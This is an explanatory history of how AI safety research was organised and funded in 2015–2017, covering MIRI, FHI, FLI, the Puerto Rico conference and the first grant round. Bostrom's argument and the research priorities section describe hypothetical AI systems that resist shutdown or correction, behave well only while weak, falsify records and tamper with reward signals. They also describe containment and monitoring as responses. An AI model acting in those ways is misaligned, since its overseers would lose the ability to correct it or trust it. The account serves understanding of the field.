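# How AI safety research was organised and funded, 2015 to 2017

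## The field before 2015

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. In 2014 two small groups, one in Berkeley and one in Oxford, did most of this work and together spent about $1.75 million a year on it. By the end of 2017 the field had research agendas, grant programmes, university centres and teams inside AI companies. Most of the people who built the field were thinking about machines far more capable than any that existed, and much of the AI profession doubted such machines were worth worrying about yet.

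Near-term risks are harms from AI systems already in use or soon to be, such as bias, unsafe vehicles, surveillance and job loss. For example, if a program that advises a hospital on treatment makes a mistake nobody foresaw and a patient dies, the doctor, the hospital and the software company can each argue that one of the others is liable. Long-term risks are harms from future systems that match or exceed people at most tasks. The usual illustration is a thought experiment by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* traces to a 2003 paper. In it, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips becomes so capable that it turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips and the means of making more.

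The machine in the paperclip story follows its instruction exactly but doesn't do what its owner wanted. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The story also illustrates an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics may also be existential risks, so an institute that studies existential risk does not necessarily spend most of its time on AI.

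### The profession's own inquiry

AI researchers had already examined the long-term question once. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, commissioned a panel on it, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists the 25 members, who included Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Tom Dietterich. One subgroup considered the pace of progress and the fear of losing control, another considered shorter-term problems, and a third considered ethics and law. After some months of email and telephone calls, the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA.

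In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) carefully limited the comparison with the biologists. The biologists had met during a moratorium, when their technique was new and developing quickly, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

The panel was sceptical overall of an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of computers designs a more intelligent one, and equally sceptical of a large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on control wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were, and to turn attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". The challenges the panel identified included privacy, systems that can explain their reasoning and their uncertainty, malware that learns about its victims, and liability for decisions about medical treatment or the targeting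 of weapons. But members agreed that research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a proper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely it was.

This was the considered opinion of people who knew the technology as well as anyone. The interim report records their scepticism but not the arguments for it. Slow progress was plainly part of the background, and the opinion could be expected to last only as long as progress stayed slow. The panel did have one lasting product. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) named the panel as the root of that study, a long-running series of reviews of AI's effects on society.

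### Berkeley: from outreach to mathematics

The people who took the intelligence explosion seriously mostly worked outside AI departments. Their oldest organisation was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to build a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky had assumed that a more intelligent machine would be more moral. He came to think this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, which it then called "Friendly AI".

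For years afterwards the institute put much of its effort into attracting public interest. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and taught courses in rational thinking. In 2013, renamed MIRI, it gave up nearly everything except research and shifted its research towards mathematics. MIRI (2013) attributed the retreat from publicity partly to competition from universities such as Oxford and Cambridge, which had begun to speak on the same subject with a prestige that MIRI could not match.

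The case for mathematics was partly that other academics could contribute to it more easily than to strategic research, on how the technology might develop and what to do about it. Good strategic research was hard to fund because few people had the background. It also rested on assumptions that other academics might not share, for instance that you can infer little about a machine's goals from its intelligence. A mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without accepting those assumptions or believing that the fate of the world is at stake. MIRI had some evidence for this. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers read and commented on one of its draft results within hours of its being posted online. Workshops were also cheap, at about $5,000 each.

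After a year's experience, MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) reported much progress, but also that newcomers to its workshops found it difficult to contribute and needed tutorials and more time. Even a problem that is easy to state may take months to learn. MIRI responded by hiring two research fellows in April 2014, paying for study groups elsewhere, and beginning an overview of its technical agenda.

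Individual donors paid for all this. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), in the year from March 2013 the programmer and cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb gave $525,000 in the cryptocurrency XRP, the investor Peter Thiel gave $250,000, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, gave $100,000. Other individuals and their employers' matching schemes added $690,000, and no money came from grants. In calendar year 2014, contributions came to $1,237,557, against a "stretch" goal of $1.7 million.

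MIRI also asked its larger donors how they had first heard of it. Of about 35 who replied, 21 named Yudkowsky's posts on two blogs, Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong, and four named his long Harry Potter fan fiction. The donations came without the conditions that a research council would impose, but the donors were a narrow circle, and MIRI admitted that it had great difficulty raising money outside that circle.

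### Oxford: grants with conditions

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur who gave the university over £70 million in all. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* repeats the institute's own legend that somebody seated the two men together at a donors' dinner. FHI's share of the money was small, enough to fund a few people for three years.

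In its early years FHI worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement, with European Union money, and its staff felt obliged to write papers in a form other academics would recognise. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of its first researchers (Sandberg 2024), places the turn to AI after 2010. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011, and hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. From 2005 to 2016 Martin's school at Oxford supplied 60% of the institute's funds. The reinsurance company Amlin supplied 20%, for a study of whether insurers who rely on the same catastrophe models might all fail together, and private donors gave the rest.

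*A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) gives an unusually frank account of FHI's finances. It contains Beckstead's notes from an interview with the institute's manager. Beckstead also worked at FHI, and warned readers about this. The budget was about £700,000 a year (roughly $1.2 million) for twelve staff, nine of them researchers. More than four-fifths of it came through two large projects, one due to end in August 2015 and the other in April 2016, with no guaranteed grant income after that. The project due to end in 2015 paid Bostrom's salary.

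At FHI, only Bostrom and Dewey could spend almost all their time on what they thought most important. Funders substantially restricted how the other researchers spent theirs, so FHI's budget overstates how much work Oxford was doing on AI. These restrictions also help to explain why two institutes with a dozen or so researchers between them had so few specialists. According to MIRI's *An Astounding Year*, fewer than five people in the world were working full-time on alignment in mid-2014.

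### Cambridge and Boston

Two more institutes existed by then, though neither had yet done much research. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Tallinn started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. Beckstead recorded that by 2014 it had received £60,000 from Tallinn and a further £24,000, and had been promised £50,000 a year for three years, £20,000 a year less than the cost of one postdoctoral researcher. The European Research Council had nearly funded a large proposal but then declined. All three founders had other full-time jobs. CSER used the reputations of the well-known people attached to it to hold workshops and get a hearing from policymakers.

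The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened in the Boston area with a public event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 24 May 2014. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists its founders as Tallinn, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. The programme in *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) covered synthetic biology, personal genetics and the economics of automation, with near-term AI and autonomous weapons assigned to the physicist Frank Wilczek.

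Tallinn had by now helped fund three of the four organisations, as a donor to MIRI and a founder of the other two. The four organisations divided the work fairly deliberately. MIRI planned to do the mathematics itself and to leave publicity to the university-based groups and most of the strategic research to FHI.

Many of the donors and recruits came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Toby Ord, one of its founders, worked at FHI and had co-founded a charity whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective causes. Effective altruists commonly compare causes by three tests. Importance is the amount of good or harm at stake. Neglectedness is how little money and effort the problem already attracts, on the reasoning that the fifth researcher on a problem usually adds more than the five-thousandth. Tractability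 is how far additional work would help. Long-term AI risk rated extremely high on importance for anyone who thought there was a real chance of extinction, and with fewer than five full-time specialists, the field was extremely neglected. The case for tractability was weaker. MIRI called its agenda "highly tractable" in 2014, but it based this on its own staff's assessment of its own researchers' progress.

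### What changed in 2014

*Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides in which Selman looks back on the AAAI panel from about five years later, reported a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers and gave progress in machine perception as the main reason. For half a century researchers had written programs for planning and reasoning on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the world, but nothing did. Selman described even Stanley, the driverless car of 2005, as driving around "blind". Deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers on large amounts of data, changed that. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Selman noted that the field had not predicted this, and that many researchers had abandoned neural networks. Companies then invested in AI on a scale new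 to the subject, and in January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build general AI.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer. In 2009 he had begun a book on existential risk in general, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest.

1. Machines will probably match people across most intellectual work at some point, and human ability is no natural ceiling.
2. AI research is itself intellectual work. A machine at that level could improve its own design, and the improved machine could do so again, so the passage from human level to something far beyond it might be quick. The mathematician I. J. Good had described this in 1965.
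3. Intelligence does not determine goals. A system could be superb at planning and still want only paperclips.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, keeps its goal unaltered and has plenty of resources. A capable system therefore has reason to resist correction and to take what people need, without any malice towards them. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had made a similar case in 2008.
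5. People may get only one attempt. A system with the wrong goal has reason to behave well while it is weak, so good behaviour in tests proves little, and by the time the error shows it may be too late to correct.

Bostrom concluded that someone must solve the problem of control before such a machine exists. The argument does not depend on a date, so slow progress in 2009 or 2014 does not refute it. It depends heavily on the second step. If improvement is gradual, people can watch systems fail in small ways and repair them, and the fifth step is much weaker. The AAAI panel had doubted the second step, and Bostrom's book gave the doubters a specific argument to answer.

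In October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) credited Bostrom, Hawking and Musk, along with CSER and FLI, with a massive increase in attention to AI risk in a year when MIRI had cut back on its own outreach.

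Many AI researchers resented the newspaper coverage of Hawking's and Musk's warnings. Selman recalled that even before 2014, the panel's members had found such warnings "too alarmist" and noticed that they came from outside the field. Neither Hawking nor Musk did AI research. The panel had also complained that novelists and futurists dwelt on utopia and catastrophe and overlooked the technology's ordinary uses and problems. Newspapers were now doing the same, and citing famous people. A researcher who had spent years getting a robot to recognise a cup could reasonably feel that the coverage had little to do with their work. Some critics responded publicly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the philosopher John Searle both questioned whether machines would have any will of their own, and MIRI published a reply.

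Selman saw no consensus on what to do, even among colleagues who now expected human-level AI. The biologists of 1975 could contain their experiments physically and ban some of them, but nobody could easily restrict face recognition, which already existed, or the autonomous systems that driverless cars require. He thought it more promising to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate modules that monitor a running system. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the field's leading textbook, had been raising the subject at AI conferences, and MIRI heard that researchers were starting to ask what they and their students could work on. MIRI had problems to suggest to mathematicians, but nobody had yet written any up for people who trained neural networks.

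## The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015 and its research priorities

The Future of Life Institute was seven months old when it set out to get AI researchers to agree on a list of problems worth working on. From 2 to 5 January 2015, it gathered about 80 people in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Tegmark wrote in *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015) that the most interesting question about AI was what to do about it, rather than what to think of it.

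The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an eleven-member scientific organising committee that included the three founders of DeepMind, both chairs of the AAAI panel, Russell, and his textbook co-author, Peter Norvig of Google. The committee was mostly AI researchers and had no one from MIRI or FHI, so the people who had worried longest about superintelligence came as guests. Tallinn, FLI and CSER provided the money and organisational support.

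After a morning of overviews, the programme gave three hours each to economics, the route to human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics, with free time for small groups on the beach. On Sunday morning, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and others discussed how and when machines might reach human level. The organisers asked everyone to save questions about what would happen after that, and whether machines would have goals, for the late-afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", where Bostrom, Musk and Selman spoke.

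The organisers invited no journalists and applied the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Popular Science reported that month, in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, that FLI had planned the meeting for at least six months without alerting the press and afterwards declined to provide a complete list of attendees. The secrecy let researchers discuss human extinction without appearing in headlines alongside Musk. It also means that outsiders, who have only the slides, the documents and the participants' recollections, cannot tell who objected to what.

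### The open letter

By the end of the conference, "essentially everyone" had signed an open letter, according to *2015*, FLI's review of its year (Conn, 2015). This was partly because of who attended. About a quarter of the people FLI names in the group photograph had founded or worked for MIRI, FHI, CSER or FLI. Signatures from outside the conference are better evidence of wider support. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 signatories on 11 January. The signatories included Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known researchers in deep learning, and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI and a member of the 2009 panel. None of the four appears in the participants' biographies in FLI's *The Future of AI* (2015). The total number of signatories later passed 11,000.

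In the Future of Life Institute's short, mild letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories agreed that AI was progressing steadily and would increasingly affect society. They recommended more research on making capable systems "robust and beneficial", which they explained to mean that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They named no danger more specific than "potential pitfalls", and did not mention superintelligence or extinction. The BBC nevertheless ran the headline "Experts pledge to rein in AI research". Popular Science correctly called the headline a falsehood, since nobody had pledged to slow research down.

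### Economics, law and the self-driving car

The substance was in an accompanying document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) drafted with comments from participants. AAAI's magazine published it in late 2015. The paper defines "robust" strictly, to mean that a system's benefits are guaranteed.

The short-term part of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" begins with economics. It calls for forecasts of which jobs machines would take over, in what order, and how wages would change. It also calls for research on which policies, from retraining to a basic income, would help people who lost their work. Another topic is why unemployment often brings unhappiness and self-doubt when whole groups in history, such as aristocrats in antiquity, lived well without needing to work. The paper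 also suggests that GDP per head would be a poor measure of welfare in a heavily automated economy.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" begins its discussion of law and ethics with liability. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, manufacturers might face 20,000 lawsuits and get no credit for the lives saved. The paper also covers privacy, the professional duties of computer scientists, and autonomous weapons, including whether autonomy can be defined precisely enough to ban such weapons and whether a ban could be enforced.

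The rest of the short-term part covers computer science, under four headings that correspond to four ways a system can fail. A self-driving car can illustrate all four.

Engineers verify a system to answer the question "Did I build the system right?" They write down requirements ψ and try to prove that the system's behaviour will satisfy them if the environment satisfies assumptions φ. For the car, φ might be that the road is dry and the sensors detect every obstacle at 100 metres, and ψ that the car never hits one. Programmers had already proved theorems of this kind about ordinary software, including seL4, a complete operating-system kernel. But ordinary software runs on a machine that its designers know completely, whereas a car's designers have incomplete knowledge of the world it drives through. Russell and colleagues suggested proving only that the car acts correctly given the information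 it has.

Proof is even harder for programs that learn. Statistical learning theory can guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a trained program's error rate will be no more than ε. But the guarantee usually requires that the training examples come independently from the same source as the situations the program will face later. A car that learned to drive in California would not meet this condition in a Boston winter. Even when the condition is met, the guarantee requires prohibitive amounts of data.

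Validity is the question "Did I build the right system?" The car may behave badly even if the engineers' proof is faultless. The assumption φ may be false, for example because the road is icy and the car slides into the obstacle. The requirement ψ may also be wrong, since a car that stops dead on a motorway has hit nothing. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" uses an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible repeatedly empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt. Its designers should have asked for a clean floor. No proof will catch this kind of mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable" against which to check the requirement.

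The research priorities paper defined security as preventing intentional manipulation by unauthorised parties. If an attacker can send commands to the car's brakes, any proof that assumed this was impossible no longer applies. Verified software would remove many of the flaws that attackers use, but not all. It would prevent flaws like Heartbleed, which caused alarm in 2014 because it affected widely used encryption software.

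Control research deals with the possibility that the other precautions may fail: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" In a self-driving car, the difficulty is largely human attention. A passenger who has been reading for half an hour may have a few seconds to understand the road and take the wheel. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" called for research on these handovers, and on how to divide work between people and machines so that human judgement is used for the decisions where it is most valuable.

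### The same headings for a far more capable machine

The long-term part deals with systems that would surpass people at most intellectual tasks. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" argues that a modest investment is justified because few researchers would confidently call the probability of such systems negligible, just as people insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen. It does not claim that such systems are near, or even likely. It cites Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

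Rutherford's mistake shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong, but experts in AI had more often been wrong by expecting progress too soon. Popular Science noted that the technology's most promising uses always seemed to be 10 or 20 years off. The insurance argument is better, but a householder knows the premium and knows that the policy will pay, whereas nobody in 2015 knew whether research done so far ahead of the machines would be useful when they arrived.

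If a single system one day ran a whole country's transport, planned better than the officials overseeing it, and could rewrite its own code, verification would have to cover versions that no engineer had seen. Gödel's incompleteness theorem complicates the obvious method, which is for the system to prove that each new version is reliable before switching to it. A consistent, sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot straightforwardly prove the reliability of a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. Russell and colleagues thought it unclear whether anyone could overcome this problem.

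Mistakes in validity, where a system meets its stated goal but behaves in unwanted ways, do more harm as systems become more capable. If officials reward a system for reducing travel delays, it might make travel so unpleasant that few people attempt it, or it might falsify the records. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" predicted something like Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, with very capable systems tampering with their own reward signals. Writing down everything the officials care about would not be practical. Nobody was close to being able to translate even a country's laws literally into a mathematical objective, and the result would work badly because legislators rely on people to apply the law with common sense. The paper instead proposed research on systems that learn values, for example by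 inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches what a person does and infers what the person wants.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also treats the transport system itself as a possible attacker. If the problems of validity and control remain unsolved, engineers might want to run the system in a "container" that limits what it can affect, and to watch it for anomalies. A container strong enough for any system might prove impossible to build, in which case it might work better to design the container and the system together.

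"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discusses control using Bostrom's argument that a capable system has reason to stay switched on. The officials might decide to replace the transport system and find that it has made this impossible. The paper calls a system "corrigible" if it does not resist shutdown or correction, and describes work on designing such a system as "tractable and useful". It also suggests studying goals of limited scope, and whether a system that heavily discounts the future would have less reason to accumulate resources.

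### Why both camps could sign

Because the short-term and long-term research shared the same four headings, the long-term work looked like a continuation of ordinary engineering. This is fair for validity. The vacuum cleaner and the transport system make the same sort of mistake, and a researcher who learned to prevent it in one would probably learn something useful about the other. The connection is much weaker for control. A car doesn't try to stop its passenger from taking the wheel, and the transport system would resist only if a machine could plan well enough to foresee its own replacement. A sceptic in 2015 could reasonably regard that as speculation, but the shared heading allowed the sceptic to support research on handovers in cars without endorsing the rest.

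The drafting also helped Etzioni and Yudkowsky to sign the same letter, which both did. The short-term part quotes a warning Etzioni made with Daniel Weld in the 1990s that society would reject autonomous agents unless somebody could make them credibly safe. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discusses the intelligence explosion only at the very end of the long-term part, with a long quotation from the AAAI panel's sceptical report, and invites researchers to "extend or critique" MIRI's approach.

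Signing the letter is therefore poor evidence that someone feared superintelligence. Bengio, who signed it, complained two months after it came out that talk of extreme danger confused the public and might put off investors and students. He also worried that "crazy people" who believed such talk might attack researchers. Both comments appeared in *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (Popular Science, 2015).

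People at MIRI saw the conference as a breakthrough. Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, wrote in its review of the year in July 2015 that he had arrived expecting to defend the idea that superintelligent machines were a serious risk, but found a quick consensus "that many challenges lie ahead". He called the conference the turning point and thought that some people would later see it as the birthplace of the field of AI alignment. He was writing just before a fundraiser, and the consensus he described was one that few people would dispute. But he had good reason to be pleased with the priorities document. It cites at least six of MIRI's technical reports, and Horvitz, Selman and Hassabis had all commented on it.

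The 23 January version of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) ended with the hope that AI would be "aligned with human interests". The version later published in the magazine added an objection to critics who called the agenda "anti-AI".

The headings also accommodated later work. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on extinction risk, described many of its own directions as approaches to the priorities of 2015. This is some evidence that the headings divided the subject sensibly, but it could also be because they were broad enough to cover almost anything.

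### What the signatories left open

The authors presented their research topics as examples and warned more than once that the list was not exhaustive. They did not rank the topics, estimate their cost, or say when the results would be needed. People who wanted to spend nearly everything on privacy and liability could therefore sign the open letter alongside people who wanted to spend nearly everything on corrigible machines. A ranking would have forced the two groups to argue about how likely superintelligence was and how soon it might come, and fewer people would probably have signed.

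It was easier to take a definite position on a single subject. That summer FLI published another letter, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and Conn counted over 3,000 AI and robotics researchers among its signatories, including LeCun and Etzioni. Economists and business leaders also followed the conference with a letter making specific policy proposals. FLI waited until its second conference, at Asilomar in 2017, to seek agreement on general principles for AI as a whole.

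The priorities document also does not discuss the companies that would build the systems. Brustein (2023), in *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, pointed out that none of the 2015 documents mentioned industrial-scale misinformation or the risk that self-interested technology companies would come to dominate the field. Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, remembered the mood in Puerto Rico as positive and collegial, and told Brustein, "What there wasn't then was giant companies competing with one another." By the time of that interview, Aguirre had helped to draft a very different letter, which described an out-of-control race between AI laboratories and called for a pause.

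He remembers the mood correctly but is too kind to the period. *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* (McMillan, 2015), a report on the conference for Wired, describes Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu as already hiring AI researchers. Google had owned DeepMind for a year, and its general counsel sat on one of the conference panels. The companies were not yet racing to release general-purpose systems, but the participants had reason to ask what would happen to safety work if they did. The question would have been awkward to raise, because three founders of one laboratory were on the organising committee and the head of another was among the signatories. If the letter had raised it, some of the most useful signatories might not have signed.

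At the end of the conference, Musk announced that he would give FLI $10 million for research grants, so the question of how much funding each kind of research deserved became a practical one.

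## The first grant competition, 2015

Musk said he donated because of the open letter. In a statement reprinted on 15 January in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015), he explained that leading researchers had said AI safety was important and that he agreed with them. The letter, which was mild enough for sceptics to sign, had led to a $10 million donation, more than five times what MIRI and FHI together spent in a year. FLI, which was run almost entirely by volunteers, now had to find researchers to fund.

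### From donation to awards

The Future of Life Institute set aside about $6 million for a first round and kept the other $4 million for later. Its call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), offered two kinds of grant. A project grant, of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, would pay a small group to work on one research question for up to three years. A centre grant, of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million, would pay for a new institution to study AI policy and forecast how the technology might develop.

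Applicants had to show that their work would make AI more robust or beneficial, rather than more capable. FLI gave priority to research that would still be useful if AI became far more capable than it was. Work on near-term problems qualified if it was likely to be a first step towards such research. FLI also wanted to fund research that nobody else would pay for, and warned that suitable projects would generally be poor candidates for grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic computer science. Universities could take no more than 15% for overheads, well below what they usually charge on federal grants.

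Applicants had until 1 March to send a summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a CV. Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that about 300 applicants asked for about $100 million in total. Expert reviewers picked roughly the strongest quarter, and those applicants had until 17 May to write full proposals of up to 15 pages. Outside experts reviewed these in confidence, and a panel of scientists met in late June to rank them and adjust their budgets. On 1 July FLI announced 37 awards, about one for every eight applicants. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation sent the money to the winners' institutions from a fund that FLI advised.

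### Why Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million

The second funder was the Open Philanthropy Project, which the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures had created to look for unusually effective ways to give. It had named risks from AI as a priority in March 2015. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000. Its staff read the first-round applications and concluded that $6 million would leave a number of promising proposals unfunded. They also thought Musk's share was unlikely to rise, however good the proposals were.

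FLI also had to spend Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Because nearly all the projects started together, it could spend the whole budget only if every project lasted three years. A one-year grant of $300,000, for example, would leave $300,000 unspent in each of the next two years. Open Philanthropy's money had no such restriction and could pay for shorter projects. Open Philanthropy's programme officer, Howie Lempel, also helped rearrange the budgets of about ten projects so that they ran for longer.

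This was the first formal competition to offer mainstream academics money for AI safety. Besides wanting to fund more projects, Open Philanthropy worried that a professor whose good proposal was rejected for lack of funds might not try again. It also thought the field was too young for anyone to be confident which lines of research would matter, so it wanted to support experts with different backgrounds and approaches. That required people who could tell a good proposal from a bad one in technical areas such as probabilistic inference.

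Technical reviewers were best placed to do that. Lempel read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy and later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei then joined the review panel. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), he argued for 11 proposals that would probably have failed in the first round otherwise. Ten of them went forward, and four won grants. Open Philanthropy also decided that in future competitions it would have people from the relevant academic field check the process and the letters to applicants beforehand.

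Another good reason to want outside judges was that the people around the competition knew one another well. Dewey, who did much of the administration for FLI, worked at FHI, which won the largest award. He was a friend and former colleague of Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision and was still an associate of FHI. MIRI won grants for both of its proposals. Its former director worked at GiveWell, and its director at the time, Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. GiveWell disclosed all of this. These ties don't show that anybody favoured a friend, and the field had so few specialists that it would have been hard to find knowledgeable judges without such connections. But Open Philanthropy was not a neutral observer when it praised the panel for not unduly favouring either mainstream academics or the existing safety groups.

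When FLI asked Open Philanthropy how much it might contribute, FLI also passed on an estimate of how many first-round proposals were of high quality. Open Philanthropy read the proposals and said it found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate implied. FLI was its partner in choosing good research, but had a reason to be optimistic because it was also a charity asking Open Philanthropy for money.

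### Which total is right

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) planned to award "about $7 million" (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts the total at $7.1 million. FLI's current programme page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, puts it at $6.5 million for the same number of recipients. The amounts FLI recommended for each award, also listed in the annual report, add up to $6,704,830.

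The figures probably measure different things. Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's contribution made $7,186,000 available, which is close to the $7.1 million. Nearly half a million dollars of that did not go to any project on the list, perhaps because some of Musk's money was tied to years in which there was nothing to spend it on. FLI then paid the grants in yearly instalments and continued them only if the work went well, so the $6.5 million is probably what the recipients finally received. The itemised list is the best guide to how the money was divided by subject.

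### Where the money went

| Subject | Awards | Amount recommended | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 23 | $3,806,883 | 57% |
| Law, ethics and policy | 4 | $1,878,892 | 28% |
| Education and conferences | 4 | $448,807 | 7% |
| Forecasting and strategy | 4 | $293,930 | 4% |
| Economics | 2 | $276,318 | 4% |

Each award is counted once, under its main subject, based on its title and, where FLI published one, its abstract. The education and conferences category contains the four awards FLI listed under that heading, including one for a summit on AI and the future of work. Some of the other classifications are debatable. Technical research includes two $200,000 projects, one at Duke University to build moral judgement into software and one at Harvard that applied economic theory to systems of many AIs. Moving both elsewhere would reduce the technical share to 51%. The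 Oxford and Cambridge centre accounts for most of the money under law, ethics and policy, and without it technical research would have received 73% of the total.

FLI had expected to spend about half the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics together, and 15% on education. Education received less than half its expected share.

Only two of the 37 awards were mainly about deep learning, although the technique had made researchers take AI safety more seriously. Georgia Tech received $121,642 to study when a deep network's answers can be trusted, and the other award was $20,000 for a project on teaching machines human concepts. Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets were partly responsible for the scarcity of deep learning projects. Before the final round, FLI had emailed applicants that a $250,000 project was much more likely to be funded than a $500,000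 one, and a $100,000 project more likely still. Some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between the rounds, though Open Philanthropy never learned why. The median project grant was about $130,000, and ten of the 32 were below the call's rough minimum of $100,000.

### Six awards

Russell's group at Berkeley received the largest project grant, $342,727, to study how a machine could learn what people value. Watching what people do is the obvious method, but it can mislead because people can't always achieve what they value. In the abstract's example, nobody has cured cancer, but that isn't evidence that people don't care about curing it. The group proposed a game with two players, a person and a machine. Both score points according to the person's goals, but only the person knows what those goals are, so both do better when the machine tries to learn the goals and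 the person helps teach them. A machine in this game that watches someone make coffee learns that the person wants coffee, whereas in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning it might learn to want coffee for itself.

Dietterich, who was president of AAAI at the time, received $200,000 at Oregon State University for work on what he called "unknown unknowns". A program trained to recognise twenty kinds of insect will usually classify a twenty-first as one of the twenty. Dietterich wanted programs that detect when something does not fit what they have learned, then act cautiously and request human help. When planning, such a program would rule out unsafe actions before looking for the best of the rest.

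Heather Roff, at the University of Denver, received $136,918 to study how to keep autonomous weapons under "meaningful human control". The phrase needed clarifying, because a soldier who has two seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine has only formal control. Newspapers were eager to cover the subject. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reproduces a news report that mentioned Roff's project first, right after Tegmark's complaint that the Terminator films distracted people from the real issues.

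Michael Webb of Stanford University received $76,318 to work out which path of taxes and subsidies would do best over several decades if machines put many people out of work. The government would need to redistribute more money, and the people still working would have to pay higher taxes. But technological progress depends on their effort, and higher taxes discourage effort.

Katja Grace received one of the smallest awards, $49,310, for AI Impacts, a project at MIRI that studied when human-level AI might arrive. The project compared the computing power of the brain with that of supercomputers and searched the history of other technologies for sudden jumps. Grace (2015) calculated in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the grant and $8,700 from FHI would together pay one part-time researcher until September 2016.

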